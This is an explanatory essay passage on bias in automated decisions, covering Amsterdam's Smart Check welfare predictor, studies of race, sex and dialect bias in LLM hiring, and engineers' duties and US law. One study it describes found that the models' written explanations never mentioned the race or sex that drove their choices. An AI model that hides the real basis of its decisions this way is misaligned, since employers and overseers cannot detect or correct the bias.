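In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had called for an end to the project because it considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead but removed features the council had objected to, such as age. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the reweighting might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

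The city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications between spring and summer 2023. The biases were the opposite of those in the first test. The predictor now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the predictor's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the predictor appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If the predictor fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports says, neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications. Privacy law prevented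 the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

The excess investigations probably occurred because the predictor learned from files in which most cases deserved investigation, which left its threshold too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones the engineers used to choose their weights. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 1,600 applications divided among several groups. That would fit the city's verdict that the analysis was inconclusive.

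In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim, written before the pilot, that the system treats people more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

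Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to test and improve the predictor. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center investigation that stopping was also a decision in favour of the caseworkers, who had biases of their own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold such systems to a higher standard than human staff. Their objection is strong because the city returned to a process that its own figures showed was biased.

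De Zwart thought no adjustment could rescue the project, because it used past behaviour to judge people's future behaviour. He suggested the city build a system to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said the many technical safeguards had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed with the defenders that the old process discriminated too, and said her group had always held that view. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

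## Language models that learned from the written record

Amsterdam trained its predictor on its own past investigations, but an employer can screen applications with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without training anything. The employer gives the model a job description and an application, and asks whether to interview the applicant. The model's answer doesn't depend on the panel's 800 hires and 1,200 rejections.

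The model's developer has already trained it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, so the label for each passage is the word the writer put next. The model can pick up prejudice from the text at this stage. In post-training, also called alignment, the developer adjusts the model with selected examples, and often with people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and certain norms. The developer's examples affect how the model treats different groups, so they can introduce a fairness model even if nobody has written down which differences are unjust.

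### Prejudice in word associations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, showed that a program can pick up prejudice from ordinary web text. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* explains that each word becomes a point in a space of 300 dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers' test asks whether a word *w* lies closer to one set of words, *A*, than to another, *B*:

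*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average similarity of *w* to *A* − average similarity of *w* to *B*

A name with an average similarity of 0.3 to pleasant words and 0.2 to unpleasant words scores 0.1, the difference between the two. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) also found this with a longer word list. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than their female counterparts were.

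Some of these associations are accurate. Caliskan and colleagues found that the embeddings also captured how men and women are actually distributed across careers, so the text correctly records a situation that may be unjust. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan advises against trying to remove such biases from the language and suggests an explicit way of deciding which ones are acceptable, which is close to asking for a fairness model.

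### Résumé experiments with opposite results

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested how models treat job applications, which word associations don't show. They used three models that turn a whole document into a list of numbers, put names at the top of 554 real résumés, and selected the 10% closest to each of 571 job descriptions. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

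The result for race depended on how common the names were. The researchers had chosen White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in text as the Black names, to match the make-up of the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. A penalty for rare names would still hurt real applicants, but it differs from a general preference for White people.

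Experiments on chat models have mostly found preferences in the other direction. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. A model that ignored sex would therefore choose men and women equally often. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women.

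Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined race as well as sex. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed the gap, and Karvonen and Marks found the same in a simple test. They then kept that instruction but added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. The models' explanations of their decisions never mentioned race or sex, so an employer could not have found the bias by reading them.

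In the broadest comparison of models by age, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with American employers.

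Every model from 2024 or later either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or had no significant gap. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or sex. The evidence for a reversal is good for the later models but weak for the earlier period, because the study includes only one model from before 2024.

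### What post-training changes

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) offers the best evidence on the cause because it compares models before and after post-training. In the study, 29 models chose between pairs of résumés for 177 occupations, with each candidate's sex, race and disability status stated outright. The table compares the post-trained models with human employers in earlier experiments.

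| Positive responses | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The researchers also tested the pretrained-only versions of ten of the post-trained models. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

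These percentages are large partly because the pretrained models had hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Post-training also increased the weight on qualifications, by 235% to 352%. Relative to that weight, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat, while the disability penalty shrank. So although the disability penalty grew in absolute terms, a disabled candidate would need less extra education to offset it than before.

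To find out why disability differed, Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully public. Among 110,295 examples about safety, those supporting the equal standing of disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This shortage is consistent with the results, but nobody has retrained the model on a more balanced set to see whether the penalty disappears.

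The developers may not have intended a 9% advantage for Black candidates. It could be a side effect of many examples that teach a model to avoid racism. But an employer that uses the model still applies that advantage, and nobody has stated an assumption behind it that a trial could test.

People can also disagree about whether the advantage is an over-correction. If Black applicants had to overcome more obstacles to get the same qualifications, an identical résumé might indicate greater ability. Wang and colleagues found a pattern that partly resembles this reasoning. The post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills, but also penalised all three groups more when a résumé listed no work experience. The researchers leave open whether the models' inferences about these groups are accurate. Gao and colleagues hold that favouring either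 group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. An employer that rejects the argument about obstacles should agree with them, but any employer needs to know which group the model favours.

A model may also learn a prejudice after its training is finished. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports an experiment in which models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and received feedback on each choice. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, yet the models developed stereotypes about the groups and were more prone to do so than people. After one bad result with a doctor from a group, human players tended not to try another doctor from that group, so they never learned that the result was due to chance.

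### How the test affects the result

Post-training can't explain every difference between these studies, because some found different results from the same models. When Rozado asked models to rate each CV on its own, from 1 to 10, women scored higher by a negligible amount. A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large gap, because a candidate who seems better by a hundredth of a point is still chosen. The order of the CVs mattered more than the candidates' sex. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

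Rozado's name swaps cancelled out the effect of candidate order, which could look like discrimination in a less careful test. *Beyond the Name* (2026) analysed 41,717 forced choices by nine models and found that one group appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as another, a gap caused by the format of the question and the order of the candidates.

Some of the newest studies find little bias from names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, who chose their comparisons in advance. None of the 36 comparisons between names remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Having the model rate applicants rather than rank them affected the results about as much as the applicants' group did. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which covers Indian and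 American names, found little or no bias on average when models had a clear job description to match against.

That last result may help explain the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. Their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and a model with few relevant facts to compare may rely more on other cues. But Rozado supplied full job descriptions and still found a preference for women, so a clear description is not enough to prevent bias when the model has to choose between two similar candidates.

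Averages can also hide gaps in opposite directions. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports on an experiment with 35,280 generated résumés for 98 occupations. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Rozado also found that models chose women more often in professions that employ more women. Stereotypes from the text therefore seem to survive post-training, even in models that favour women overall.

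The preferences for race and sex don't always go together either. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a study in which five leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a test on Indian job advertisements in which most models steered equally qualified women towards lower-paid work.

### Dialect after the names are gone

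Even if an employer deletes the names, an applicant's writing can still reveal their background. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One set paired tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers never mentioned race, but the models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of these writers, compared with 62.1% of writers of standard English.

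Post-training had not removed this prejudice. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, produced words such as "aggressive" and "lazy". Its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, produced words such as "brilliant" and "passionate". But when dialect was the only cue, GPT-3.5 still produced "lazy" and "aggressive", and its stereotypes were no weaker than GPT-3's.

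Newer models show the same split between names and dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, whether the people in short texts were hireable. On average, a Black-associated name raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.1 percentage points, while African American English lowered it by 30.5. Both effects had the same direction in all 19 models.

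Törnberg argues that testers can easily spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", so developers have corrected that bias and left less visible ones alone. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias stronger. Developers may have corrected the treatment of names in hiring without changing how models judge the dialect.

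An employer's preference for formal English could justify a lower score for professional tone, but 16 of the 19 models also rated writers of African American English as less intelligent, which doesn't follow from their grammar. A better reason for caution is that Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts and deliberately filled one version of each with features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that the stereotypes grew stronger as such features became more frequent, so the penalty for a typical application is probably smaller.

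### Measuring the direction before correcting it

In the hiring example, these effects can nearly cancel out in the totals. Suppose a language model accepts half of the 500 group A applicants with the credential, or 250 people. In group B, 450 applicants with the credential write standard English and 50 write in a dialect that the model penalises. If Törnberg's average gaps apply, the model accepts 53.1% of the 450 and 19.5% of the 50, or about 249 people in total. An auditor who compared only the totals would find almost no difference between the groups, although the model accepted dialect writers at a far lower rate than everyone else.

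Suppose that all 500 B applicants write standard English. The model accepts about 266 of them, compared with 250 from group A. If the employer assumes that the model repeats the panel's prejudice and lowers the threshold for group B, it widens a gap that already favours that group. In the mixed case, a lower threshold would mostly help B applicants who were not at a disadvantage.

In the argument's second and third steps, past decisions become labels and an accurate predictor repeats them. These steps don't fit this case well, because the model never saw the panel's decisions and post-training can push its choices in the opposite direction from the prejudice in the text. The sixth step also changes, because the developer makes a choice about fairness before the employer's engineers begin, and the engineers may not know what that choice was.

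Engineers can still measure how prejudice in the training data affects a model. Using the same prompt that the employer will use, they can swap the names on their own set of job applications, rewrite passages in another dialect and change the order of candidates. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in four models to below 2.5 points by editing the models' internal calculations. They found the patterns of activity that distinguished Black from White candidates and men from women, and set each to its midpoint for every candidate. This amounts to blinding the model to race and gender, and it requires access to the model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model usually lack.

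Tests also need to cover each job separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's hiring algorithms, which are not general-purpose language models. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm's results met the American legal standard for adverse impact on Black applicants. Earlier research that pooled the vendor's data had found very little adverse impact. The preference for Black candidates in many chat models is therefore not evidence that hiring software in general now favours them.

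## Do engineers have a duty to choose and to compensate?

The final step of the argument is that someone has to choose an assumption about past injustice, state it openly and compensate for past bias, and that this task falls to engineers. This step combines three claims: engineers must state their fairness model, they must compensate for past bias, and they are entitled to decide which model applies.

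Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In the hiring example, an engineer could state a fairness model without compensating for anything, by writing in the documentation that the predictor treats all 200 rejections of B applicants with the credential as correct and leaving the labels alone. An engineer who changed the 200 labels to "hired" and told no one would be compensating, but under an unstated model. An engineer who explained both options to the employer's directors and built whichever they picked would have stated the model but left the decision to them.

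### The case for a duty

The case for giving engineers this task has four premises.

1. Engineers can foresee that a predictor trained on prejudiced decisions will harm people.
2. Every predictor in use relies on some assumption about its labels, so leaving the labels alone is also a choice.
3. Engineers are well placed to see that assumption and to change it.
4. The codes of their profession require them to avoid discrimination.

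Engineers have less excuse than they once did for not foreseeing the harm. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. More recent studies mostly find that practitioners know about the problem, including those not formally responsible for it.

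However, an engineer can foresee the risk that a panel is prejudiced. The national study of British medical schools found that some panels were prejudiced and some were not. This risk is a good reason to investigate a panel before copying its decisions, but it does not show that those decisions need correcting.

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

The idea that technical work involves moral choices is older than machine learning. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid such choices. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has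 no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

The same reasoning applies to the hiring file. Suppose the employer is deciding whether to reverse the 200 rejections. Let *q* be the probability that the panel was prejudiced and all 200 people could do the job, and assume that otherwise none of them could. Let *w* be the cost of shutting out one able applicant and *h* the cost of one bad hire. Leaving the rejections in place has an expected cost of 200*qw*, and reversing them has an expected cost of 200(1 − *q*)*h*. Reversing them is therefore better whenever

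*q* > *h* / (*h* + *w*)

If the two mistakes are equally serious, the employer should reverse the rejections when *q* is above 1/2. If shutting out an able person is three times as bad as a bad hire, the employer should do so when *q* is above 1/4. Two engineers who both put *q* at 0.4 could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a statistical error.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities for other people to act on. An engineer could likewise deliver scores and leave the threshold to the employer. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

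A more concrete reply is that someone chooses a predictor's label before any score exists. A score of 0.6 for B applicants with the credential is correct as the chance that the panel would hire them. If the same number appears on the employer's screen as "suitability", it is correct only if the panel was fair, and a manager who sets the threshold may never learn that anyone made that assumption. In *On Predicting Recidivism* (2022), Justin Biddle similarly argues that developers of reoffending scores such as COMPAS make value judgements throughout the design, not only when they set a cutoff.

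This is a strong reason for engineers to state their assumptions, because the people who use the scores often cannot work out those assumptions themselves. It is a weaker reason for compensation, since the formula can favour leaving the labels alone. It also doesn't show that engineers should set *h* and *w*, since they can ask the employer for both.

### Can engineers see the problem and fix it?

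Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested how roughly 400 AI engineers handled faulty data. Most were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was a graded assignment, and another 60 were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on an international maths test for adults, using the kind of biographical facts that appear on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with the real scores. They also had the programs assess candidates who were identical except for gender.

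The researchers randomly gave the engineers one of four sets of materials. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the registered plan for the experiment, describes the faulty data as a "dataset of convenience". This dataset contained people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, which biased the sample against women.

| What the engineers received | Effect |
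|---|---|
| Faulty data only | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative data | Less bias |
| Faulty data and a reminder that it might be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they were less scattered |
| Faulty data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder |

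The researchers also varied the incentives within each group. Some students needed a higher accuracy to pass than others, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement. Engineers with representative data responded more strongly to these incentives and worked longer. Their extra effort and responsiveness accounted for a third of the benefit of better data.

A reminder can make engineers' programs more accurate without making them less biased. Suppose a woman's true score is 260 and two engineers' programs predict 230 and 250. If a reminder changes the predictions to 239 and 241, the average squared error falls from 500 to 401, but the programs still underrate her by an average of 20 points.

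Engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did not write fairer programs than the others. However, two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

The experiment is good evidence that data matters more than who the engineers are, and that telling engineers about bias does little to remove it. The hiring problem is probably harder than the one in the experiment. There, the sample was faulty but the labels were real test scores, whereas the employer's labels may themselves be wrong, and the employer can't buy a corrected copy of its panel's decisions. But the bootcamp participants averaged only 1.2 years of work experience, and more experienced engineers might have made better use of the guide.

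Studies of working engineers also find gaps in their skills. Deng and colleagues describe one study in which engineers tried to make a predictor fair by deleting sex from the data, and another in which many engineers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant. Training may also narrow what engineers look for. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews described fairness in terms of how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the software. The other articles put more weight on history and power, which someone would need to study to explain why the panel rejected 200 people.

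Engineers can see some of a predictor's assumptions, such as which column they used as the label, more easily than anyone else can. They are less well placed to judge whether those assumptions are true. Better data, the remedy that worked best in the experiment, is usually something a manager has to pay for.

### What a professional code can require

The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. One principle is "Be fair and take action not to discriminate." Under the code, members should also evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly, take special care with machine learning, and report signs that a system might cause harm.

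"Take action" requires more than good intentions. An engineer who trains a predictor on the panel's decisions without checking them would find it hard to claim to have followed the code. But the code doesn't specify which fairness model to use. Someone who thinks fairness means applying one formula to everybody could read the same words as forbidding separate thresholds for groups A and B. The code therefore supports a duty to investigate and disclose much more clearly than a duty to compensate.

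It also has limited force. Many engineers are not members of the society, and its most severe penalty is loss of membership. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, many of whom described weak enforcement of ethical standards, though nine people are too few to show how common this is. The moral reason for the principle, that careless design can harm people, still applies to engineers who never signed up to a code.

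### Who has the authority to choose

Engineers are not elected, but the fairness models they choose affect who gets jobs, loans and police attention. Citizens who disagree with an engineer's view of past injustice cannot vote against it. Engineers may also have different values from the general public. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey in which AI practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the public gave more priority to safety and privacy.

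In practice, technical staff often make the choice anyway. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Asked who interprets what fairness requires, nine named technical or subject experts, seven named teams from several departments, and four named managers or other leaders. Ten said their organisation kept no official record of fairness requirements, so an outsider would struggle to find out what those organisations had decided.

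Green and Hu object to this kind of hidden choice, arguing that technical definitions of fairness rest on "undisclosed normative positions" and that mathematical language makes disputed judgements look certain. One definition they discuss requires a predictor to treat people similarly if they are similar by a given measure. But people who disagree about fairness usually disagree about which similarities count. In the hiring example, two applicants with the same credential are similar if the panel was prejudiced, but may not be if the panel was fair.

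This is a convincing objection to engineers deciding alone, but it strengthens their duty to state the model. A council, a works committee or a board of directors can't debate an assumption it has never seen. For the hiring predictor, the engineers might state that the label is the panel's decision, that they assume half of the 200 rejections were mistaken, that they base this on a trial in which 10 of 20 rejected applicants succeeded, and that the head of personnel approved the assumption. Someone who disagrees then knows what to challenge and whom to ask.

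Such a statement needs plain language. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) gave about 500 Americans with management experience an expert's opinion for or against using an algorithm. Some read it in ordinary prose by a sociologist, while others read the same opinion by a physicist, with the claims repeated in mathematical notation. The mathematical version moved managers' recommendations about a quarter of a standard deviation toward the expert's position, even though it contained no new argument. Managers might accept an engineer's fairness model for equally poor reasons if it is presented as a page of equations.

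Who should approve the model depends on whose decision the predictor affects. A private employer has the authority to set its hiring standards within the law, so its directors can approve a model after hearing from applicants and staff. A city that investigates welfare recipients needs public approval. Consulting people does not in itself give them a say. Amsterdam, for example, consulted a council of benefit recipients about Smart Check but continued the project after the council called for it to end.

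### When responsibility is spread over many people

An engineer might also say that the client chose the label, the manager set the deadline and a vendor built the model. There is a lot of truth in this. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners or researchers reported that companies gave work on fairness and related problems less priority than other AI development. Teams often had to fit their tests into a schedule that product developers had set, which left time only for superficial checks. Small companies had the most trouble, because many were struggling to survive and had no specialist staff.

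Boufaied and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees what happened when fairness competed with performance, ease of use or deadlines. Sixteen left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. Only three used measures designed to compare groups or individuals, while eleven relied on ordinary accuracy measures. One interviewee said no such conflict arose, because nobody had asked the team to make the system fair.

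These figures come from a small sample, and some interviewees worked on subjects such as wireless communication, where a predictor may not judge people. The larger review also depends mostly on what practitioners told researchers. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. But according to both sources, many engineers lack the time and authority to correct a predictor on their own.

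Company practice has improved. Deng and colleagues found that before 2022 companies seldom tested for fairness unless an individual pushed for it or a public scandal forced them to. Since 2023, more practitioners have reported regular procedures and specialist roles. The researchers warn that these can become paperwork that changes nothing, and recommend giving named people the power to act on the test results.

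Vendors make responsibility harder to trace. An employer that rents a language model does not know which examples its developer used in post-training, and the developer does not see the employer's applicants. Deng and colleagues cite research that calls this limit on what each company can see an "accountability horizon".

People who share responsibility should still answer for the parts they control. The vendor's engineers can say what the labels were and which groups they tested. The employer's engineers can run the model on their own applications with the names swapped. Managers can pay for a trial and delay the launch. An engineer whose manager refuses all of this can still record the problem and report it. One of the 26 interviewees delivered on time but told the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. Almost any engineer could carry out this modest duty without much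 power. A duty to compensate needs the organisation's cooperation, so it makes more sense to assign it to the employer than to one engineer.

### Should the correction happen somewhere else?

It may seem odd to correct an injustice in a computer program if it began in schools, courts or hiring policy. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton support part of this objection in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). They compare much of the research on fair machine learning to the approach in political philosophy of describing a perfectly just world and then trying to make the real one match it. A just world might have equal selection rates, but that does not tell us how the present gap arose, who is responsible for it, or what forcing the rates to be equal will do.

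They distinguish two situations that look the same in the hiring data. If the employer's own panel turned away 200 able people, the employer caused the injustice and should put it right. If other employers kept those people out of the junior posts where they would have learned the work, this employer did not cause the injustice, and offering training may do more good than changing labels.

Even in the first situation, changing the labels would help later B applicants, most of whom the panel never saw, rather than the 200 people. To make amends to the people it wronged, the employer would have to contact them, as St George's did when it offered places to three applicants it had turned down. "Compensation" in the engineer's sense corrects only future predictions, so an employer that has done it may still owe something to the people its panel rejected.

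A correction to the program can also fail because of what happens outside it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues warn against judging a program's fairness without considering the people and institutions around it. Suppose the corrected predictor recommends 250 applicants from each group, but the managers who make the final decision accept everyone recommended from group A and only 60% of those from group B. The employer would then hire 250 people from group A and 150 from group B, even though the engineers' tests would show equal treatment.

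Green and Hu add that concentrating on a single decision can distract people from the laws and institutions that cause the inequality. But they also give a reason why engineers can't just leave the problem to others. A predictor relies on old patterns, so it can miss the effects of reform. Their example is a society that reduces reoffending among people of colour while the courts go on using scores based on the old rates. In the hiring example, suppose the panel was fair and the 200 rejected applicants did lack writing skills. Schools then improve, and every new B applicant with the credential can do the job. A predictor trained on the old file will still give them 0.6. Even if the correction belongs in schools, engineers have to check that the predictor does not undo it.

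### Compensating for a prejudice that did not exist

Compensating for past prejudice can wrong people if the engineers are mistaken about that prejudice. If the panel was fair, an employer that splits 500 places equally between the groups gives about 100 of them to B applicants who can't do the job. Up to 100 able A applicants, who never rejected anyone, then miss out on jobs because of the engineers' mistake. The B applicants hired by mistake may suffer too, if they fail and lose their jobs.

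Leaving the labels alone has the same weakness, because it shuts out able B applicants if the panel was prejudiced. The employer is as responsible for those rejections as for the ones a correction would cause, because it is making new decisions about new people, even if its engineers left the labels as they were.

The possibility of error is therefore a reason to look for evidence before choosing either course. A trial of 20 rejected applicants would cost far less than 100 bad hires, and the employer could base the size of the correction on the result. An engineer with no evidence of prejudice in a particular panel has a duty to help find out whether it exists, but not yet to compensate for it.

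### Deciding not to build

If an employer can't find out whether its labels are prejudiced, and a mistake would do serious harm, the right decision may be not to build the predictor. Selbst and colleagues describe a "solutionism trap", in which engineers fail to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. An engineer who is asked only which fairness criterion to use may never get to raise that possibility. The duty to state a fairness model should therefore include saying when no available model has enough support.

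Refusing to build also has consequences, which people often overlook. In the other half of their survey, Cowgill and colleagues gave about 500 managers hiring and lending cases. In both cases, the algorithm's results were uneven between groups, but the existing human process was worse. Some managers read an article arguing that AI bias is unavoidable, some read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and some read neither.

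Managers who read that bias is unavoidable recommended the algorithm less strongly than managers who read nothing, by 0.28 standard deviations. They also thought lawsuits more likely, and there was some evidence that they were less interested in checking how the human process performed. Those who read the article comparing algorithms with people recommended the algorithm more strongly, by 0.19 standard deviations. The managers were answering a survey and had no real applicants to consider, so the effects may not be the same size in companies. But the result suggests that warnings about bias can lead people to abandon a predictor without asking whether the alternative is fairer. The researchers add that human decisions are harder to audit, so an organisation that returns to them may reduce its risk of being sued without reducing discrimination.

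In the hiring example, an employer that rejects the predictor could replace the old panel with a lottery among everyone who has the credential, or with a work test that all of them take. An engineer who advises against building the predictor should assess these options as carefully as the predictor.

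## When the law requires compensation and when it forbids it

An employer trying to correct its panel's prejudice can break American law in two ways. It risks a disparate impact claim if it uses a predictor that rejects far more of group B without good reason, and a disparate treatment claim if it solves that problem by treating B applicants differently.

### Two rules that pull against each other

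The disparate-impact rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, had confined Black workers to its worst-paid department. On the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect in 1965, it began requiring recruits to its other departments to pass two general aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. Black applicants, whom the state had sent to inferior segregated schools, met these requirements far less often, and the company could not show that either requirement was related to the work. The Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful even if the company meant no harm. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the rule later spread to housing and credit, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of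 1964.

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has up to three stages. Applicants must first show that a particular practice burdens their group. A predictor that copies the panel selects 30% of group B and 50% of group A. B's rate is therefore 0.6 of A's, and American regulators long treated any ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well and harm their group less.

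Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the second stage might protect almost any accurate predictor, because accuracy looks like proof of relevance. Accuracy alone shouldn't protect the hiring predictor, because perfect agreement with the panel's labels proves only that the program can predict the panel's decisions. The employer would still need evidence that the panel chose better workers.

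Disparate treatment does not require hostility. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that discarding the results was disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit. The ruling still lets employers consider race while they design a test, before anyone takes it. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim, so an A applicant can sue on the same terms as a B applicant.

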